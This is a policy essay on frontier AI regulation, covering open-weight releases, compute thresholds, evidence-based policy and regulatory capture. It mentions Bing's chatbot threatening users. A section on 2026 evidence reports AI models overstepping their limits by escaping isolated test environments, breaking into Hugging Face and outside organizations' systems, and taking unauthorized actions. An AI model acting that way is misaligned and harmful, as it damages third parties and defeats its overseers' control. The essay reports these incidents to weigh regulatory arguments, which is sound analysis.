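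The European Union's AI Act, which the French open-weight developer Mistral and others lobbied to soften, instead partially exempts open models. Developers that publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source license don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from others, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it stops "exactly where frontier models start" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

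Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the worked example, that much computation would cost $40 million, so neither modifier would take on those duties. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop new downloads from the provider but not the use of existing copies.

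### How much risk do open weights add?

Whether to restrict open releases depends on their marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, earlier open models and a search engine. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions on open weights or rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. In an experiment that RAND, a research institute, had published that January, teams with access to a language model planned biological attacks no better than teams with only the internet.

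That evidence is now out of date. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices serious help with biological weapons. Those protections, such as filters and account bans, depend on the developer's control of the model. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so even at the longest lag Epoch AI found, 14 months, open models would have reached the general level of those 2025 models by the fall of 2026. This inference relies on general benchmarks, and a model can match another overall while knowing less about viruses.

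Developers can measure part of the risk before release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. The model therefore passed roughly the test that SB 1047 would have required.

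Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material far better than models with conventional safeguards. But the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

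Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can miss the risk that builds up over a series. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test, yet the total increase after ten releases may be large. On the other hand, an American law that stopped only American releases would achieve little if people could download an equally capable Chinese model for free. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe on the scale these laws define to an open-weight model, which is reassuring about past models but is little evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

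### Meta's changing position

In 2024 Meta was the most important American company releasing open weights, and its Llama models were the usual example of what SB 1047 would endanger. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, a "clean break" from Llama according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), though Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

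In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that can run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted American open models to beat those of DeepSeek and Moonshot and opposed restricting access to foreign ones. Nolan also saw commercial motives, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and releasing open models would set the company apart.

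Constantin reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights. In October Meta announced an open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave this model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Meta now seems to decide model by model whether to publish weights. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while selling only closed frontier models, and has since published open weights too.

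Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, more than nine months after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not end open release. The release is a weak test of the law's effect, though, because the model may fall below the law's threshold. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. If only those 42 billion count in the earlier rule of thumb, training the model on an assumed 40 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about equal to the European one. Later stages of training would add to the total.

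The federal proposals could revive the dispute. The SAFE AI draft would allow emergency orders to halt a model, but such an order can only stop a hosted model, not copies that people have already downloaded. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. For an open model, that approval is the government's last real chance to intervene, so a cautious agency would have reason to refuse open models more often than hosted ones.

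## Is the danger too speculative to legislate on?

Many opponents deny that there is any danger to weigh against the laws' costs and their effects on openness. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained in a March 11, 2024 letter to California senators, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, that developers would have to "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok."

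Opponents also argue that nobody has seen the harm, so legislators can't describe the model that would cause it and should instead punish people who misuse models. They add that if legislators do try to identify dangerous models in advance, the law will need a proxy for danger, such as training compute, which opponents consider a poor one.

### Waiting for evidence

In August 2024, eight business groups and think tanks called the harms that the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They pointed out that nobody had misused a large AI model to cause mass casualties. On December 16, Casado (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer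 systems." One of his good examples was OpenAI's GPT-2, which many people had thought too dangerous to release, though much stronger models had since done little harm.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, made a more technical objection in an August 7, 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that SB 1047 relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said it was too early for such regulation, Goldman reported. He wanted companies to agree on safety policies first.

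Andrew Ng put a number on the risk of extinction. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which dates from after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, multiplied three guesses about the next 100 years:

0.1% (a leading AI system goes rogue) × 1% (no other system helps stop it) × 1% (it gains the means to kill everyone) = 1 in 10 million

With eight billion people alive, that is an average of eight deaths a year, too few to justify much regulation. But if the first guess were 1 percent and the other two 10 percent, the answer would be 1 in 10,000, or 8,000 deaths a year. Ng's second guess looks especially low, because systems that companies train in similar ways may share the same fault. He called the calculation hypothetical and asked for a more rigorous study. The calculation also leaves out the smaller catastrophes that the bills define.

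Waiting for proof is sensible when the first accident is small enough to learn from, but not when it is irreversible. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence against a rare one. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 percent, there would still be a 66 percent chance of getting through four years without one. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

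They also argue that uncertainty can justify postponing "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But it is a reason to adopt "process" rules, such as registration and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. Companies often have reasons not to produce it themselves. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing.

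By this test, Casado's argument has little force against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report. It has more force against the MONITOR Act, under which the government could refuse a release. SB 1047 falls between the two because it combined testing with a duty to prevent harm.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. In 1965, a doctor urged Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence." This comparison is less convincing, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The tobacco case shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but such a demand may still be reasonable.

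In his August 11 reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with biological and other weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also warned that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law.

### Rules for uses or for models

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (January 27, 2025), Perault, who works on policy at Andreessen Horowitz, compared AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Perault argued that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices already apply to people who use AI, although prosecutors might need more training. Ng made a similar comparison with electric motors in TIME in August 2024.

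Perault claims that governments regulate how people use a technology, "not how it's made." That approach suits most AI harms so far, such as biased lending, and it is how governments have treated computers. But governments do inspect how drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors are made, because punishment after a disaster comes too late.

Some dangers also arise before a model has any users. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a law against misuse would do little if the courts could not reach the thieves. Requiring the developer to protect the weights might prevent the theft. A developer could also lose control of a model while testing it or using it for internal research, and there may then be no criminal to punish because nobody meant to do harm.

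### Training compute as a measure of danger

Ng told the Senate that regulating large AI models made as much sense as regulating "high horsepower motors," since even a small motor could power a weapons laboratory. The European Union does, however, limit the engine power of motorcycles that young riders may use, and engine power is easy to check. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), discussing what counts as an AI start-up, warned that "any kind of threshold is made to be gamed." *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the AI developer Cohere, recommends that policymakers replace or supplement fixed compute thresholds. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom also warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

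A smaller model can catch up with a larger one in two main ways. The first is through better training methods. If these cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The second is through training on a stronger model's answers, which also lets developers reach similar abilities with less computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

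The other way is to let the model compute for longer when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or making many attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb for this. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, counts each tenfold increase in computation at the time of answering as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. For a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the usual computation per answer, the sum is:

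24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, over six times California's threshold, although the law would treat it as a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold. If a normal answer cost one cent, an answer at this level would cost $100. That is too much for a free chatbot but cheap for an attacker who needs only a few answers.

The rule has limits. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and that a model of GPT-4's generation could not have made good use of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were raising those plateaus quickly, and OpenAI had already demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. The same trend makes stolen or openly released weights somewhat less dangerous, because whoever has them must still pay for the computation to run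 the model.

So the objection is right about measurement. Muse Spark Open may be a real example. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, but by the earlier estimate, its training may have used only a tenth of the compute set as California's threshold.

In the best defense of thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept this and recommend using compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for examination. They would then use tests of what a model can do to determine which precautions it needs. They also note that a cloud provider can check a developer's compute figure without learning the developer's secrets.

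The alternatives are worse filters. Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on a company's market presence, and Ng suggested the number of users. These could work for disinformation, which needs a large audience. But they would miss a model that a company uses only internally, and one user might be enough for a biological attack.

Large developers also benefit from better training and longer reasoning, so the first model with a new dangerous ability is still likely to come from a developer with a lot of computing power, and cheaper models will follow. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar argument on the grounds that, up to GPT-4, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators early warning of a new danger, but it is poor at containing the danger once smaller developers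 can reproduce it.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 with more than 10^25. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to avoid examining harmless models, or lower it to catch dangerous models that were trained efficiently. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training compute is useful for initial screening but isn't enough to regulate by on its own.

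### How the evidence changed by 2026

In 2024, opponents could fairly call loss of control a prediction. But on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model got into the real systems of outside organizations. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

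The circumstances partly explain this. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took a series of unauthorized actions. After studying its own cases, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

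Developers may also miss such events. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic overlooked a fourth case when it first searched 141,000 test transcripts. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. It hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. California's duty to report incidents often depends on death or injury, and nobody reported either, so it probably did not apply. The public learned of these cases largely because the companies chose to disclose them.

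Chamber of Progress wrote in 2024 that models "spun out of control" had "no basis in reality." That claim is no longer tenable. Ng's reason for his first guess was that advanced systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law, and the incidents undercut that reason too. They bear much less on his other two guesses, since a model that breaks into a company during a test is still a long way from being able to kill everyone. NetChoice's statement that nobody has used these models to cause mass casualties remains true.

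The argument for regulating only uses weakened more, because the break-ins happened during testing and no customer had asked for them. Its defenders can still say that existing law is enough. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law on September 29. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." If the suit succeeds, Perault's position will look stronger, although a court order issued after a break-in comes too late to prevent the first one.

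Lofgren's objection that the science is immature may even have gained support. Some of the incidents arose from badly configured safety tests, and a law requiring more testing would depend on companies and auditors doing it well. The incidents hardly affect the dispute over compute thresholds. Critics of those thresholds have a stronger case now that models use more computation when answering.

Developers have also begun to report that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern." In November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had reached its internal threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observation of current ones. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks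 as they had up to October 2025. At that rate, models would improve as much in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law as they previously would have in four. But Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Employees had warned of these dangers earlier. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published a letter warning of risks up to human extinction and asking for protection when they raised concerns. That September, over 100 current and former employees of the largest developers supported SB 1047. Their inside knowledge gives the warnings some weight, but the letters contained few facts outsiders could check. The ARI letter of September 2026 cited "multiple whistleblower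 accounts" as grounds for binding standards, also without details. Such warnings are better evidence for whistleblower protection and audits than for any particular estimate of the danger.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members presented a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it," Liu reported. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified, telling senators that they needed reliable information about what people had "actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Casado had asked for much the same in 2024, when there was less to observe.

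### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

Lofgren also wrote that SB 1047 was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Many critics outside the industry share this complaint. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* cites Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who objected that the term "AI safety" had come to mean a set of speculative risks. People in the industry make the argument too. Ng warned the Senate that political leaders had "limited bandwidth" and might neglect products that were already risky.

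AI research does neglect some present harms. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. But its figures don't suggest that fear of catastrophe caused this neglect. False information and discrimination were the most common safety topics, well ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks. *Brainrot* suggests that companies concentrate on risks that are easy to identify or that the law already covers. If so, a law on one risk may draw attention to it, but that wouldn't explain why other risks are neglected.

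Supporters of SB 1047 replied that a legislature can pass more than one law. The Nation (2024) compared the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. Wiener listed nine other California bills on subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the AI bills on present harms. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills around the time he vetoed SB 1047, so the fight over catastrophic risk did not stop California from acting on other harms. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm, with rules for uses such as hiring and separate duties for models with systemic risk.

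By 2026 the two camps were also working together more. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media signed the ARI letter alongside groups concerned with extinction. The Brennan Center for Justice, best known for its work on voting and civil liberties, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which calls for an investigation with a view to regulation.

The objection is more serious in Congress than in California. Wiener pointed out that Congress often combines proposals into one package, while California usually considers them separately. In a package, members can accept weaker rules on discrimination or privacy in exchange for protections against catastrophe, especially if the final law also overrides state laws.

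## Do safety laws protect the largest companies?

Another objection to frontier AI laws is that they would favor the largest developers. Critics say these companies encourage fear of catastrophe because strict rules would shut out smaller rivals. Other critics say the companies talk about safety to escape strict rules. Both criticisms can be true of the same company at different times or on different bills.

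### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often seeks regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. One of Stigler's examples was a limit on truck loads in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s. Trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, could carry 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000. If the states had cared only about wear on the roads, the number of stations would not have mattered.

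Stigler explained regulatory capture by asking who finds it worthwhile to organize. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and gives five companies $20 million each. Few customers will fight over a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added an explanation of how such rules win public support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers profited from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists argued publicly for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle's explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, and it leaves open whether Sunday drinking did any harm.

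### The charge against the leading developers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast the researchers and campaigners who believed AI could cause a catastrophe as the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies didn't want to compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

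The critics had some evidence. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." That month Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft owns many such data centers, while most start-ups rent theirs. A 2025 paper in the journal AI & Society, which Longterm Wiki summarizes, argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by industry.

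But Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* pointed out that Andreessen's campaign against regulation benefited his firm's large AI portfolio. If a financial interest discredits other people's arguments, it also discredits his.

### Do the laws keep rivals out?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $3.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, that is 7 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 0.7 percent for one that earns $500 million, and less than 0.02 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could fall harder on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

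The company with $50 million in revenue, however, is exempt from the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which start at $500 million. These thresholds put the burden on established companies, unlike the Texas truck limit, which held back their challengers. A start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must first raise hundreds of millions of dollars for computing, so it is unlikely to be stopped by a cost of 0.7 percent of revenue that it would pay only after succeeding. Dario Amodei gave a similar answer to Sacks in 2025, noting the exemption in SB 53 and adding that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This defense depends on the threshold, so it would be weaker for the federal draft of June 2026, which sets it at $50 million.

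Developers' positions on SB 1047 in 2024 are also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety laws protect the largest companies. The largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all objected to the bill, though they should have welcomed it if they saw it as a barrier against rivals. The two developers that came to favor it, Anthropic and xAI, were challengers at the time, and Anthropic had about 500 employees.

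That evidence has limits, since a company might want a federal license that keeps rivals out and still oppose a state law that exposes it to lawsuits. Licensing could protect established developers far more than disclosure does. Suppose a start-up spends $30 million a month on staff and computing, and a regulator takes six months to approve its first model. The start-up needs $180 million before it can sell anything, while an established developer keeps earning money from its older models as it waits. Altman's 2023 proposal could have had this effect, although he also told the senators that he didn't want to burden small companies. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, could have the same effect.

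Whether a limit on the pace of development would protect the leading company depends on the limit's form. If every developer must wait three months before passing some level of capability, a company that is six months ahead stays six months ahead. If nobody may pass that level until safeguards exist, the followers catch up while the leader cannot advance, so a leading company that wanted to protect its position would choose the waiting period.

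The charge is most persuasive when it concerns open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives limit its prices, so it would gain from rules that made open release harder. In December 2026, after Amodei described his work on AI legislation in a long post on X, commenters accused him of trying to suppress open-source competitors. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports that the post drew nearly 1.9 million views. But SB 53, the law Anthropic is best known for supporting, has no rules that make open release harder.

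Amodei wrote in the post that he had read public choice economics, the field that studies capture, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation mostly makes no sense. His conclusion is too sweeping for licensing but reasonable for the disclosure laws that have passed. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技), carries the whole post in translation.

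### Safety as a way to avoid oversight

The opposite charge is that companies use safety work to keep regulators away. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technologies that companies present as answers to worries about privacy, fairness and safety also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence." Its examples include synthetic data and federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay on users' own devices. A company can then argue that it never collected the data, so a law on data collection doesn't apply. The paper also covers safety tests and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends). A developer that runs its own tests can tell legislators that it is already handling the problem and that a law would only hinder it.

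A safety test can find a real danger even if it also helps a company's lobbyists. The problem is when a company offers voluntary work in place of a legal duty. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and receive relief from state AI laws in return.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the same pattern in 2024. On August 29, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on research and testing, which AI Now took as a sign that the government would regulate in step with industry experts. Yet large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might." OpenAI fits the pattern because it signed an agreement and opposed the bill, but Anthropic fits it poorly, having cautiously backed the bill a week before signing.

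Rules can also favor large developers by exempting them. Andreessen Horowitz's preference for regulating only uses would put most duties on the companies that build products on large models, and many of those companies are small. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement as a game in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it. In the game, weak safety rules for the specialist alone could make the final product less safe than no rules at all, plausibly because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both raised safety and performance. These results depend on the game's assumptions.

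### How the companies' positions changed

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked the Senate for a licensing agency (May) | Opposed SB 1047 (August) | Sought relief from state laws (March 2025); asked Congress for mandatory rules (September 2026); proposed limits on superintelligence (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Asked the Senate for a testing and audit regime (July) | Sought changes to SB 1047 (July), then cautiously favored it (August) | Endorsed SB 53 (September 2025); draft federal bill leaked (October 2026); said federal law should mainly be a floor (December 2026) |
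| Google | Preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator (June) | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Asked for a federal override of state frontier laws (March 2025); agreed to sign the EU code (July 2025) |
| Microsoft | Proposed licenses for advanced models and data centers (May) | Called for restraint jointly with Andreessen Horowitz (November) | Signed the EU code (2025) |
| Meta | Signed voluntary White House commitments (July) | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU code (July 2025) |
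| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, signed a call for a six-month pause (March) | Musk supported SB 1047 (August) | Agreed to sign only the safety chapter of the EU code (July 2025) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen published his "bootleggers" essay (June) | Opposed SB 1047 | Funded a super PAC that fights state AI laws (from 2025) |

The EU code in the table is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

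OpenAI's position has changed the most. When Altman asked for licensing in 2023, OpenAI had the strongest public model and no licensing bill was close to passing, so the request carried little risk for the company and could have slowed its competitors. SB 1047 was an actual bill that would have imposed legal liability, and OpenAI opposed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous."

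In September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), the request covered testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. Euronews reported the change in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards under American leadership, while listing an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

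On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants AI labs to agree on the limits. OpenAI refers to a measure called perplexity, which tracks how well a language model predicts text. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

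Downes's reading is harsh but understandable, since the limits would be "evolving" and OpenAI also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. An agreement that rivals haven't joined places no burden on OpenAI. The September request is a stronger commitment because Congress could act on it and delay OpenAI's releases. OpenAI could also gain from such a law, because it would bind rivals and help restore public trust after the break-in.

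Anthropic has supported regulation more steadily and has faced opposition for it. Amodei wrote that an investor made extreme threats to get the company to oppose SB 1047, and that parts of the government later treated it with hostility, partly because of its push for state laws. But the company also stood to benefit from regulation. It has had a public safety policy since 2023, so SB 53's requirement that large developers publish one raised rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. A reputation for safety also helps it hire researchers and win cautious customers.

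Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted something stronger than SB 53, and that the bill's author compromised so that at least one other large developer would stay neutral. After the law passed, Anthropic supported stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also says the company played a key role in Illinois's law. Amodei is describing his own company's efforts, and outsiders can't easily check his account because much of the work took place in private.

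The other companies' positions also fit their interests, though loosely. Microsoft first supported a licensing scheme that suited it as an owner of data centers, but by November 2024 it had joined Andreessen Horowitz in arguing that any regulation's benefits should outweigh its costs. Meta had the most to lose from rules on releasing models openly, while Google wanted uniform rules for products it sells almost everywhere. Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent. It speaks for start-ups, but it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

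Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain by profit, because the bill would have covered xAI too. He had warned about AI for a decade, though he was also suing OpenAI at the time and might have welcomed its regulation. His later record is mixed. According to the news site TensorFeed, in May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on federal review of AI after calls from Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, hours before it was due to be signed.

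### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required frontier developers to write safety plans, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Hashim was critical of the draft as a whole but thought its rules on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

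The dispute was mainly about evaluators, the power to stop a model, and state laws. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would need no license and could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's story.

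That condition prevents an obvious bribe, but the developer can still choose an undemanding evaluator. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $5 million and takes ten weeks, while a quick one costs $500,000 and takes two. By choosing the quick one, the developer in the earlier example, whose model earns $20 million a month, would save $4.5 million in fees and avoid losing about $37 million in sales. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

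While working at OpenAI, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped propose a better version of this idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), private regulators compete for business, but governments license them and set the results they must achieve. Anthropic's draft would not license evaluators, so they could not lose a license for missing a danger. Even a licensed market may not be enough. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models one, warns that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can discourage them from improving their methods. It recommends that governments pay them routinely and withhold the money if they miss a danger they should have found.

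The Commerce Department would need a court order to stop a model. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

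Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft's standard was also hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the department would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

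Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Hashim acknowledged that the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress did much the same. But Anthropic's draft would have gone further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for model safety, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules as models improved.

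Anthropic had a reason to fear government power. That summer the administration had used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models after a series of hurried phone calls. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. This reading of the draft is plausible, and it fits the charge of avoiding oversight much better than the charge of shutting out rivals, because a company that wanted officials to block its competitors' models would be unlikely to make blocking so difficult.

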